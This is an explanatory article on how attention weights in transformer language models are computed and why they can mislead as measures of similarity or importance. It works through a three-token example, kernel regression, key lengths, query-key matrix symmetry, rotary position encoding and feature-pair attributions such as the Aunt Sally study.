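# Attention weights as normalised similarity: what they can and cannot be read as

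## What is an attention weight and how is it computed?

An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, computes for a pair of positions in a text. The network has a vector, or list of numbers, for each position and updates it by mixing in vectors from other positions. Attention weights are the coefficients of that mixture. The weights for any one position add up to 1, so they look like percentages, and people routinely plot them and interpret them as showing which words the model "looked at".

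Attention started as an aid to machine translation. Recurrent networks, the standard design before the transformer, read a sentence word by word and compressed it into one vector of fixed size. In an example from *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, a recurrent model with a state of 768 numbers has to summarise 1,024 tokens in those numbers, while one attention layer of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, keeps about 1.6 million numbers available for the same text. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) dropped the recurrent network and introduced the transformer, a translation model whose positions exchange information through attention alone.

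### Tokens, layers and the running representation

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up a starting vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table. Each embedding has 512 numbers in the 2017 model. A token starts from the same embedding in every sentence, even when its meaning depends on the sentence. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give the examples "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too wide". "It" means the chicken in the first sentence and the road in the second. The vector at "it" therefore needs information about the chicken or the road, and in a transformer only the attention computation moves information between positions.

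A language model repeats that computation in each of its 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward network, which processes every position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector it receives, so the vector at a position is a running sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study from the AI company Anthropic, calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at a position into probabilities for the next token.

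By the middle of the stack, the vector at "road" represents more than the word "road", because earlier layers have added information from the rest of the sentence. When people speak of the attention weight between two words, they are describing a comparison of the running sums at those words' positions.

### One head, step by step

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel on the same input. Each head has its own learned matrices and produces its own attention weights. The computation below is for a single head and the token at position i, in a model that processes text from left to right.

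The head begins by making three new vectors out of each token's vector x. It multiplies x by three different matrices, fixed during training:

qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q,  kⱼ = xⱼ W_K,  vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

The query, the key and the value are just three linear projections. In the 2017 model, each one shrinks a vector from 512 numbers to 64. Textbooks tend to describe the query as what a position is looking for, the key as what it offers, and the value as the content it passes on. This is a decent metaphor, borrowed from databases.

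A small example makes the rest concrete. Take a text of three tokens and a head whose queries and keys have only d = 4 numbers. The current token is the third. Its query is q = (2, 0, 0, 0), and the keys of the three tokens are

k₁ = (2, 0, 0, 0),  k₂ = (1, 0, 0, 0),  k₃ = (0, 2, 0, 0).

Next comes the attention score. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, which means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and divides by the square root of d:

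sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

The dot products are 4, 2 and 0. Since √4 = 2, the scores are 2, 1 and 0.

Dividing by √d changes the weights a good deal. Vaswani and colleagues reasoned that if the entries of q and k are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has mean 0 and variance d. With 64 entries, a typical dot product would be around 8 in size, and dividing by √64 = 8 brings it back to around 1. They suspected that without this step, large dot products would push the next operation, softmax, into a region where training hardly changes anything. In the example, token 1 gets a weight of 0.665 with the division and would get 0.867 without it. The ranking of the tokens is the same either way, but how decisive a weight looks depends partly on a scaling constant that the designers chose.

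The dot product can also be written without queries and keys at all, by substituting their definitions:

qᵢ · kⱼ = xᵢ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) xⱼᵀ

The product in brackets is the query-key matrix. Given two token vectors, it alone determines the content part of the score. The rest of the score depends on position, which must be added separately because a dot product contains no information about word order. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each embedding at the network's input. In the small models they trained, Elhage and colleagues added it just before the query and key projections.

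Then the head applies the causal mask. A left-to-right model learns to predict the next token, and it would learn nothing if it could copy that token from further along in the training text. So the head replaces the score of every later position with minus infinity:

sᵢⱼ = −∞ for every j > i

In the example, the current token is the last one, so the mask removes nothing. If the text had a fourth token, its weight in the third token's mixture would be exactly 0, whatever its key. Models don't use this mask when they process a whole text at once, as the 2017 translation model does with the source sentence.

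Softmax turns the scores into weights. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes everything positive, and divides each result by their total:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

The sum runs over all positions m that the mask leaves visible. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which total 11.107, so the attention weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If one score is 1 higher than another, its weight is e times as large. A score of 0 still produces a positive weight, so token 3 receives 9 per cent even though its dot product with the query is 0.

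With the weights in hand, the head averages the values:

rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Values need not have the same length as keys. Here they have two entries: v₁ = (−0.2, 0), v₂ = (2, 0) and v₃ = (0, 3). The whole calculation for the third token then looks like this:

| Token | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.133, 0) |
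| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (2, 0) | (0.489, 0) |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.270) |
| Total | | | 11.107 | 1.000 | | (0.36, 0.27) |

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the result always lies between the values. For example, the point (0.36, 0.27) lies inside the triangle with corners v₁, v₂ and v₃.

Last comes the output projection. The averaged vector is too short to add to the running representation, so the head multiplies it by a fourth learned matrix, W_O, which in the 2017 model stretches 64 numbers back to 512. Multiplying first and averaging afterwards gives the same answer, and Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, use that order to write the head's output as a weighted sum of projected values:

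oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ ṽⱼ,  where ṽⱼ = vⱼ W_O

A projected value is what a token would add to the running representation if it had all the attention weight. In the example, W_O is the identity matrix, so the projected values equal the values and the head's output is (0.36, 0.27).

Queries and keys determine the attention weights, while values and the output projection determine what information the head moves. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two computations are completely separable. For example, replacing v₁ with any other vector would leave token 1's weight at 0.665.

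### Many heads, many weights

Vaswani and colleagues gave each attention layer eight heads and described the layer's output as the heads' results concatenated and then multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that multiplying each head's result by its own block of that matrix and adding the products gives the same output. So a layer adds to the running representation the sum, over all heads and all visible tokens, of attention weight times projected value.

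There is therefore no single attention weight between two words. The 2017 model's encoder, which processes the source sentence, has six layers of eight heads, so every ordered pair of positions has 48 weights. These can differ widely because each head has its own query-key matrix. The order of the pair also matters, because the weight that "it" gives to "chicken" is computed from the query at "it" and the key at "chicken", while the weight in the other direction uses the query at "chicken" and the key at "it". A reported weight of 0.6 on a word comes from either one head or an average over several, and readers need to know which.

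### Scores and weights

The attention score is the scaled dot product of one query and one key, and it can be any real number. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1. Each weight depends on the scores of all the visible tokens, because they all contribute to the sum in the softmax denominator.

The literature uses the term "attention scores" inconsistently. Elhage and colleagues use it for the values before softmax and call the values after softmax the "attention pattern". Many others use "attention scores" to mean the weights. Cunningham and Cirone use both terms for the weights in a single sentence, which reports that raw attention weights performed worst of the measures they compared and concludes that "attention scores" are unreliable. The word "weight" is also ambiguous, because machine learning researchers use it for the learned entries of matrices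 such as W_Q. Those entries stay fixed once training ends, whereas the model computes attention weights afresh for every text.

### What an attention map looks like

An attention map is the table of all the weights of one head on one text, with a row for each query position and a column for each key position. So far, the running example covers only the third row. To fill in the others, suppose the second token has the same query as the third, (2, 0, 0, 0). We don't need to specify a query for the first token, because it can attend only to itself.

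| Query position | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Every row sums to 1. The mask sets every weight above the diagonal to zero, so the attention map of a left-to-right model is always a triangle. Rows 2 and 3 have the same query, so they give tokens 1 and 2 the same scores, but the weights differ because the sum used to normalise row 3 also includes a third token.

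Real maps have hundreds or thousands of rows, so people draw them as heatmaps, with darker or brighter cells for larger weights. Researchers say that a position "attends to" the positions where its row is large. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026), a monograph on the mathematics of attention, catalogues several recurring patterns. Some heads show a band along the diagonal, where tokens attend to their neighbours. Others put nearly all the weight on the token just before, or link verbs to their subjects and pronouns to the nouns they stand for. Still others have large weights all the way down one column, usually the first, as in the maps that Cunningham and Cirone print from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta.

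Maps like these have been persuasive from the start. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that self-attention "could yield more interpretable models" and printed some examples in an appendix. In one, many heads in the fifth layer connect the word "making" to "more difficult" several words later, completing the phrase. In another, two heads have very sharply focused weights for the word "its", apparently identifying what it refers to. The examples cover only a few sentences and heads, with no count of how often the pattern holds and no test of how altering the weights affects the translation.

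### Three ways to read a weight

The most common way to explain attention is through similarity. Jurafsky and Martin begin with a simplified version in which the score is the dot product of two token vectors, and they describe the output as a sum of earlier tokens' vectors weighted by their similarity to the current one. They later add queries and keys as a refinement but keep the word "similarity". In the simplified version, they note, a token would normally match itself best. But if the weights in the running example are read as similarities, token 3 resembles token 1 most, token 2 less, and itself least, which is a reason to question that reading.

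The same chapter also describes the weight as how much a token should contribute to the output. *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* similarly describes weights as "determining how much each position contributes to the output". This reading concerns the head's output rather than the similarity between tokens. In the example, it would mean that token 1 supplies about two-thirds of the output (0.36, 0.27), token 2 a quarter and token 3 the rest.

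The boldest reading of an attention weight is that it measures a token's importance for the model's prediction. If the model answers a question about a contract and some head puts a large weight on the word "not", then on this reading "not" mattered for the answer. Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation: they remove or mask part of the input or the model and measure how much the output changes. In the running example, if the reading is right, deleting token 1 should change the model's next word more than deleting token 2. Cunningham and Cirone write that interpretability researchers commonly treat weights as importance, often without saying so, and cite several earlier papers that object to this.

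The three readings can differ because different amounts of computation separate the weight from what it supposedly measures. Similarity depends only on the vectors that go into the score. Contribution also depends on the values and the output projection, which don't affect the weight. Influence on the prediction depends on all of these and on the other heads in the layer, the feed-forward networks and every layer above.

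## In what sense does an attention score measure similarity?

In 1964, the statisticians Nadaraya and Watson each published a method for predicting an outcome at a new point by averaging the known outcomes, with more weight given to examples closer to that point. The formula for an attention head has the same form. This is the best argument for reading attention weights as similarities, but working through the comparison also shows where that reading fails.

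### Attention as kernel regression

The Nadaraya–Watson method needs a kernel, a function K that returns a positive number for any two points, usually a larger one the closer they are. Given examples with inputs kⱼ and outcomes vⱼ, the prediction at a new point q is

f(q) = Σⱼ vⱼ K(q, kⱼ) / Σₘ K(q, kₘ)

*Transformer with Fourier Integral Attentions* (2022) matches the keys to the inputs of the examples, the values to their outcomes, and the query to the new point. Softmax attention is the case where K(q, k) = exp(q · k / √d).

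The usual choice in statistics is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−|q − k|² / 2σ²), which falls off with distance in a bell curve. The result depends heavily on the curve's width σ, called the bandwidth. Dive into Deep Learning fits 40 noisy points with this kernel. With σ = 0.1 the prediction follows individual noisy points, with σ = 2 it flattens towards the overall average, and with σ = 0.5 it follows the true curve closely except near the ends.

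Is attention's kernel a Gaussian too? Expanding the squared distance settles it:

|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2 q · k

Here |q| is the length, or norm, of the vector: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Solving for the dot product, dividing by √d and exponentiating gives

exp(q · k / √d) = exp(−|q − k|² / 2√d) × exp(|q|² / 2√d) × exp(|k|² / 2√d)

The distance factor is a Gaussian kernel with σ² = √d, the variance that *Elliptical Attention* (2024) gives for recovering standard attention. The query-length factor is the same for every key, so it cancels when the head divides by the sum, but the key-length factor varies between keys and remains. Craig, Chatterjee and Tibshirani (2025), in *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction*, make the same expansion starting from the Gaussian kernel and conclude that the two kinds of weight are equal when all the vectors have the same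 length, and that otherwise long vectors can dominate the attention weights. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) obtains an exact match using an identity for vectors of length 1, a condition that some newer attention designs enforce.

The running example has keys of unequal length. With √d = 2, its weights break down as follows, leaving out the query-length factor:

| Token | Squared distance to q | Distance factor | Key-length factor | Product | Attention weight | Weight from distance alone |
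|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.718 | 2.718 | 0.665 | 0.522 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.779 | 1.284 | 1.000 | 0.245 | 0.407 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.135 | 2.718 | 0.368 | 0.090 | 0.071 |

The keys k₁ = (2, 0, 0, 0) and k₂ = (1, 0, 0, 0) point in the same direction as the query, so both have a cosine of 1 with it, but token 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of token 2. A factor of 1.28 comes from k₁ being closer to the query than k₂ is, and the remaining factor of 2.12 comes from k₁ being longer.

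A long key can also get more weight than one that matches the query exactly. Suppose token 2's key were (3, 0, 0, 0), which is as far from the query as before but on the other side. Its score would rise from 1 to 3, and the weights would become 0.259, 0.705 and 0.035. Token 1, whose key is identical to the query, would lose most of its weight to token 2, whose key is longer and further from the query. This happens because the dot product keeps growing as a key gets longer in the query's direction, whereas a Gaussian kernel is largest when the key equals the query.

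Craig and colleagues also point out that moving all the points by the same amount changes attention weights but not Gaussian weights. For example, adding (0, 1, 0, 0) to the query and all three keys leaves every distance unchanged, but the scores become 2.5, 1.5 and 1.5. Token 3's weight rises from 0.090 to 0.212, equal to token 2's.

A reader cannot tell from the weights alone which geometry produced them. Dive into Deep Learning has a worked example whose scores are negative squared distances, so length plays no separate part. Its weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the same as in the running example, but its squared distances are 0, 1 and 2, while the running example's are 0, 1 and 8.

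### The length of the query sets the sharpness

The query-length factor cancels, but the query's length still affects the weights because the distance also depends on it. Doubling the query doubles every dot product, so in this example it sharpens the weights exactly as leaving out the division by √d would.

| Query | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 |
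| (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 |

A query of length zero would give each token a weight of one third, and a very long one would give token 1 nearly all the weight. In machine learning, a number that divides all the scores to control this effect is called a temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the weights, and one above 1 flattens them. The bandwidth has the same effect in the kernel picture, and *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* identifies it with the square root of the temperature.

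The bottom row of the table is hard to reconcile with reading attention weights as similarity. The longer query is farther from all three keys, and its squared distance to k₁ has risen from 0 to 4, yet token 1's weight has increased. So a token that gets a weight of 0.87 from one position and 0.67 from another isn't necessarily a better match for the first position, which may just have a longer query.

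### Key lengths in trained models

The practical effect of key length depends on how much it varies within a head. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* (2026) recorded the keys that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, computed while generating 128 tokens from a short technical prompt. Key lengths varied widely within each layer, and the typical length grew substantially with depth. These results cover only one model and one prompt, and they pool all the heads in a layer. Keys are compared only within a head, so the part of the spread that comes from differences between heads cannot affect any weight.

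*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) examines 5,888 heads in 16 models. For each head, it divides the largest squared key length by the average squared key length, so a head whose keys all have the same length gets a 1. Layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector before the heads use it, constrains the average but does not limit the longest key. Even models with random, untrained weights have a ratio of about 1.5.

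*KeyDiff* (2025), a method for choosing which stored keys a model can discard to save memory, is based on the observation that most keys and queries have similar lengths and that direction affects the scores more than length does. It also reports that most scores are small and almost always negative. A longer key gains weight only where its dot product with the query is positive. If the score is −1, doubling the key makes it −2, which lowers the key's weight. *Sparse Attention as a Range Searching Problem* is therefore wrong about negative scores when it says that a long key draws more weight from any query that isn't at right angles to it.

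In some heads, the shortest keys even get the most attention. *A Simple and Effective L₂ Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (2024) found that this link was strong in some heads, such as head 10 of layer 7 in the model it examined, and weak in others. Negative scores could produce this pattern, since a shorter key then has a score closer to zero, and therefore higher. The paper instead attributes the pattern to direction, because the short keys have a few very large entries that seem to align them with a direction that suits many different queries. Setting those entries to zero changed the attention maps significantly.

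The derivation means that anyone who wants to call an attention weight a similarity has to check the key lengths in each head first. It does not predict that longer keys get more weight in a real model.

### A score compares two different projections

So far we have discussed the similarity of a query to a key. When people say that two words are similar according to an attention map, they mean the tokens, and the kernel interpretation has a deeper problem with that claim. Ordinary kernel regression compares a new point with examples of the same kind, whereas attention compares a query and a key that come from different projections of the two tokens' vectors. Dive into Deep Learning justifies learning such projections on the grounds that a fixed distance treats every query alike, while a verb may need its subject from several tokens away. The verb can need its subject in this way even if the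 two tokens don't resemble each other.

With M for the query-key matrix, the score is

sᵢⱼ = xᵢ M xⱼᵀ / √d,  where M = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Mathematicians call such an expression a bilinear form because it is linear in each of the two vectors separately. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager and colleagues, 2025) describes M as defining an "alternative metric" on the space of token vectors. This is a loose use of "metric", which strictly means a measure of distance that is the same in both directions, never negative, and zero only from a point to itself. A score can differ between the two directions or be negative, and a token's score with itself can be lower than its score with any other token.

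The running example already illustrates most of this. Token 3's lowest score, 0, is with itself, and it scores 1 with token 2. In the other direction, token 2 has the same query as token 3, so it also scores 0 with token 3's key. The causal mask would hide that last score in this text, but the score would be used if the same two vectors appeared in the opposite order or if the model had no mask.

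If the head used the same matrix for queries and keys, the score would be symmetric, and no token could have a negative score with itself. Even then, a token might not score highest with itself, since a longer key in a similar direction could give a higher score.

### Splitting the query-key matrix

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part S, which is unchanged when its rows and columns trade places, and an antisymmetric part T, which changes sign:

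M = S + T,  S = (M + Mᵀ) / 2,  T = (M − Mᵀ) / 2

Cirrincione (2026), in *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer*, works out what each part does to a pair of tokens. Adding the scores in the two directions leaves only S, and subtracting one from the other leaves only T:

sᵢⱼ + sⱼᵢ = 2 xᵢ S xⱼᵀ / √d
sᵢⱼ − sⱼᵢ = 2 xᵢ T xⱼᵀ / √d

The symmetric part, S, sets the average of the two attention scores between a pair of tokens, and the antisymmetric part, T, sets how far those scores differ. For tokens 2 and 3 in the running example, S contributes 0.5 in both directions. T adds 0.5 when token 3 attends to token 2 and subtracts 0.5 when token 2 attends to token 3, so the scores are 1 and 0. A token's score with itself comes entirely from S, because xTxᵀ is zero for every x.

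If any part of the matrix deserves the name of similarity, it is S. But S can also reward tokens for being different. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. If two tokens have components aᵣ and bᵣ along direction r, then

xᵢ S xⱼᵀ = Σᵣ λᵣ aᵣ bᵣ

Sharing a component raises two tokens' score if its eigenvalue λ is positive and lowers it if λ is negative. A kernel in the strict mathematical sense cannot have negative eigenvalues.

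*On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) computed these eigenvalues for all 9,512 heads of 14 openly available language models, from the six-layer distilgpt2 to Mistral-Small-24B. In every head, exactly half of the nonzero eigenvalues were negative. In GPT-2 small, where token vectors have 768 entries and queries have 64, each head has 64 positive eigenvalues, 64 negative ones and 640 zeros.

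Such regularity looks like a discovery about language, but O'Desky proves that it follows from how a head is built. A short calculation makes the reason visible. A token's score with itself is the dot product of its own query and key, and for any two vectors

q · k = ¼ |q + k|² − ¼ |q − k|²

If each query has n entries, the right-hand side is a sum of n squares minus another sum of n squares. The 2n quantities being squared can vary independently as long as the token's vector has at least 2n entries and the two projections don't overlap in some special way. The symmetric part then has n positive and n negative eigenvalues, regardless of what the model has learned, if anything.

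The theorem clarifies two earlier findings. Migliarini counted 33 negative eigenvalues among 64 in one GPT-2 head and suggested that they caused its "self-suppressing" behaviour. O'Desky shows that this count covered only the 64 largest of the head's 128 nonzero eigenvalues. Since every head has negative eigenvalues, their presence alone can't distinguish this one. Cirrincione found that about 50 per cent of the eigenvalues in a small trained model were negative and attributed this to training, which does nothing to discourage them, but the theorem offers a simpler explanation.

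Training does determine the size of the eigenvalues. By O'Desky's classification, the positive eigenvalues outweigh the negative ones in 57.4 per cent of heads, the negative outweigh the positive in 14.1 per cent, and the rest are close to balance. The split varies widely between models, with the positive side dominating in 79 per cent of heads in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, but in only 23 per cent in BLOOM-7B1, a multilingual model. Overall, more heads mainly raise the score for shared components than mainly lower it, but every head does some of both.

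O'Desky also measured how much of each matrix is symmetric, as the sum of the squared entries of S divided by that of M. For random query and key matrices, the expected share is 1/2 + 1/(2N), where N is the number of entries in a token vector, which gives 0.5007 for GPT-2 small. Between 76 and 99 per cent of heads lie above this baseline, depending on the model. This is a real bias towards symmetry, but a head can be above the baseline and still be almost half antisymmetric. Some heads are almost entirely symmetric, and for those heads it is fair to call the score a two-way relation between tokens.

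### How the training objective shapes the matrix

Saponati and colleagues attribute the balance between S and T to what the model learns to predict. Each training step changes M by a sum of terms β xᵢᵀxⱼ, where i is a token the model has to predict, j is a token in its context, and β depends on how j affected the error.

Models such as BERT, an early language model from Google, learn to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so token i can serve as context for j, and j for i. The two terms are transposes of each other apart from their values of β, so if those values are similar, their sum is roughly symmetric. Saponati and colleagues assume the values are similar. They acknowledge that such training hides only 15 to 30 per cent of the tokens, and estimate that about a quarter of the updates come in matching pairs.

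A left-to-right model always predicts the later token from the earlier one, so the matching term is never added. For this case, Saponati and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the token vectors, that M develops more columns than rows with very large entries. Each column of M multiplies one entry of the attended token's vector, so a few large columns give a few entries of that vector an outsized effect on the score.

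They then measured both properties in dozens of published models. The symmetry score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and −1 for an antisymmetric one. (The printed formula contains a factor of 2 that doesn't fit this range, so the values are safer to compare with each other than to convert.) The direction score is −1 when only columns stand out and 1 when only rows do. These are medians over layers:

| Model | Training | Symmetry | Direction |
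|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both sides | 0.51 | −0.08 |
| BERT-tiny | both sides | 0.77 | −0.79 |
| ModernBERT-base | both sides | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| GPT-2 | left to right | 0.15 | −0.58 |
| Llama-2-13B | left to right | 0.17 | −0.15 |
| Mistral-7B | left to right | 0.00 | −0.58 |

The symmetry result holds up fairly well, although ModernBERT is about as asymmetric as GPT-2. The direction result is less consistent: BERT-tiny is more lopsided than any left-to-right model in the table. Published models differ in many ways besides their objective, so the better evidence comes from the 12-layer models that Saponati and colleagues trained themselves, using both left-to-right and two-sided training. On all three datasets, symmetry started near zero and ended higher with two-sided training.

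In another experiment, they started two-sided models with identical query and key matrices, which made them perfectly symmetric. In five of six comparisons, these models reached the ordinary model's final loss sooner. But training also removed some of the symmetry, which suggests that one-way relations are somewhat useful even in a model with no built-in direction.

Saponati and colleagues report a symmetry score of 0.00 for Mistral-7B, whereas O'Desky finds a bias towards symmetry in left-to-right models. Their different measurements could explain this apparent conflict. Saponati and colleagues compute one matrix per layer, while O'Desky looks at each head separately and counts a head as biased if it exceeds the baseline by any margin.

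### Position enters the score

Most current language models also make the score depend on how far apart two tokens are. The common method is rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If both vectors turn by the same angle, their dot product stays the same, so only the difference between their positions matters. With R for the rotation that corresponds to one step, the score is

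sᵢⱼ = qᵢ R^(i−j) kⱼᵀ / √d

Different pairs turn at different speeds. In the original design, the fastest pair turns by one radian (about 57 degrees) per token. In a head with 128 entries, the slowest pair takes roughly 54,000 tokens to make a full turn.

In the running example, let the first two entries be the fast pair. Token 1 is two positions back, so its dot product with the query becomes 4 cos 2 = −1.66. Token 2 is one position back, so its dot product becomes 2 cos 1 = 1.08. Token 3 is at distance zero, so its dot product stays 0. The scores are now −0.83, 0.54 and 0, and the weights are 0.138, 0.545 and 0.317. Token 1 had the perfect match and two-thirds of the weight, but now has the smallest weight. If the same entries turned at a hundredth of the speed, the weights would stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to three decimal places.

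Fast pairs let a head distinguish neighbouring positions, and slow pairs let it compare content over long stretches with little regard to distance. O'Desky describes RoPE as using a different bilinear form at each distance. A head with this encoding therefore has no single query-key matrix, and how similar it scores two tokens depends on the distance between them. Even a head with identical query and key projections is symmetric only at distance zero, because rotating forwards isn't the same as rotating backwards. O'Desky's symmetry figures for the two RoPE models in the sample, Pythia-70M and Mistral-Small-24B, are for distance zero.

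Older and less common position schemes leave the matrix unchanged. GPT-2, like the 2017 transformer, adds position vectors at the input. The score then expands into four terms. One compares content with content, two compare content with position, and one compares position with position, so a token can score highly because of its position alone. The BLOOM models use ALiBi, which subtracts a fixed penalty for each step of distance. With a penalty of 0.5 per step, the scores in the running example fall from 2, 1 and 0 to 1, 0.5 and 0, and the weights become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, the same as when the query's length was halved.

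## What do a query and a key match on?

A score is high when the token at the query position has one property, the token at the key position has another, and the head has learned to pair the two. The two properties can be quite different. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes how this works in an induction head, a type of head that continues repeated text. If the query token is X, the best key is a token that came right after an earlier X. When "Aunt" appears again in a text that has already mentioned "Aunt Sally", the head attends from the new "Aunt" to "Sally" because "Sally" followed "Aunt" before, even though the two words aren't alike.

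Similarity between two tokens can even lower their score. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, using 185 sentences of the form "{five cities} are all cities in {country}", in which one of the five cities was foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. In the running representation, a country and its own cities had an average cosine of +0.17. After the head projected the country to a query and the cities to keys, that average fell to −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere.

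### Writing a score as a sum of feature pairs

To find out which properties a head pairs, researchers first need a list of the properties in each token's vector. These properties, called features, are directions in the space of token vectors that a person can label, such as "first name". Researchers find them by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. In a joint review by several research groups, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath say that these networks reveal many of a model's concepts, though imperfectly.

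Knowing the features at each position does not explain the attention between positions. *Progress on Attention* (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues) described the core remaining problem in its study of attention as explaining why models attend where they do. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) answered part of this question with QK attributions (Q for query, K for key), a method that breaks an attention score into contributions from pairs of features.

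The first step is to write both token vectors as sums of features:

xᵢ = Σₘ aₘ fₘ + rᵢ,  xⱼ = Σₙ bₙ fₙ + rⱼ

Each f is a feature's direction, and a and b measure how active the features are at the two positions. The remainder r contains a constant term and whatever the autoencoder did not reconstruct.

The second step puts these sums into the bilinear form from the previous section and multiplies out:

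sᵢⱼ = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ bₙ (fₘ M fₙᵀ) / √d + terms containing rᵢ or rⱼ

Each term in the double sum pairs a query feature with a key feature. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) treats the part of the term without the feature activities, a and b, as the pair's potential. The activities depend on the text, but the potential comes from the model's learned matrices and is the same for every text. A large positive potential means that the two features raise the head's score when they are active together, and a negative one means that they lower it.

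The third step is to sort the terms by size and read the names of the features in the largest ones. The terms add up exactly to the score if the remainder terms are included. In models with rotary position encoding, position also affects the potentials, so the formula needs adjusting.

In the running example, the score between token 3 and token 1 is 2. Suppose that token 3's query (2, 0, 0, 0) is the sum of (1.5, 0.5, 0, 0) from feature A and (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0) from feature B, and that token 1's key is the sum of (1, 1, 0, 0) from feature C and (1, −1, 0, 0) from feature D. The score then has four terms:

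| | Key feature C | Key feature D |
|---|---|---|
| Query feature A | 1 | 0.5 |
| Query feature B | 0 | 0.5 |

The pair A and C supplies half of token 1's score. We can test this by removing C from the token's key, which lowers its score from 2 to 1 and its weight from 0.665 to 0.422. Its value vector stays the same, so any change in the model's output comes from the change in the head's attention weights.

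### Aunt Sally

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". Their earlier tracing method had shown only that the model predicted "Sally" because it attended to "Sally" in the first sentence. They did not consider this a useful explanation because it left out why the model attended to that word rather than another.

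The feature pairs show a two-stage process. In the first stage, some heads at the token "Sally" attend to the "Aunt" just before it. Their scores come mainly from "first name" features on the query side and "title preceding name" features on the key side, which are active on words like "Aunt" and "Mr.". These heads carry information about "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", where the model then represents the word as an aunt's name.

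In the second stage, a small group of heads at the final "Aunt" attends back to "Sally". Their scores are higher for names in general, and higher still for the names of aunts and uncles. The additional increase for aunts and uncles depends on the first stage, because the word "Sally" alone doesn't indicate that she is an aunt.

To test this account, Kamath and colleagues took the heads most responsible for the link, roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally", but only in the part of each head that computes the scores. The model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead. The change did not affect the information the heads would take from "Sally" if they attended to it, so the result is good evidence that they attend to it because of these features. An attention map alone could not have shown this, because the weight from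 "Aunt" to "Sally" could be just as large if the heads attended to any name.

The number of heads involved complicates the test. When Kamath and colleagues held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", later heads compensate by attending to it. They also left open what role position plays. If a text mentions several aunts, the model presumably needs to know which came last.

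### Several matches in one score

A small change to the prompt shows two separate matches. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", the model predicts "Sue". One large term pairs "Mary" on the query side with "token after 'Mary'" on the key side, and another pairs "name of aunt/uncle" with itself. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", are small, so the two matches contribute independently. The constant term on the query side also contributes by combining with general name features on the key side, which biases these heads toward names whatever the query. A single score for how well "Mary" and "Sue" match would combine all three contributions.

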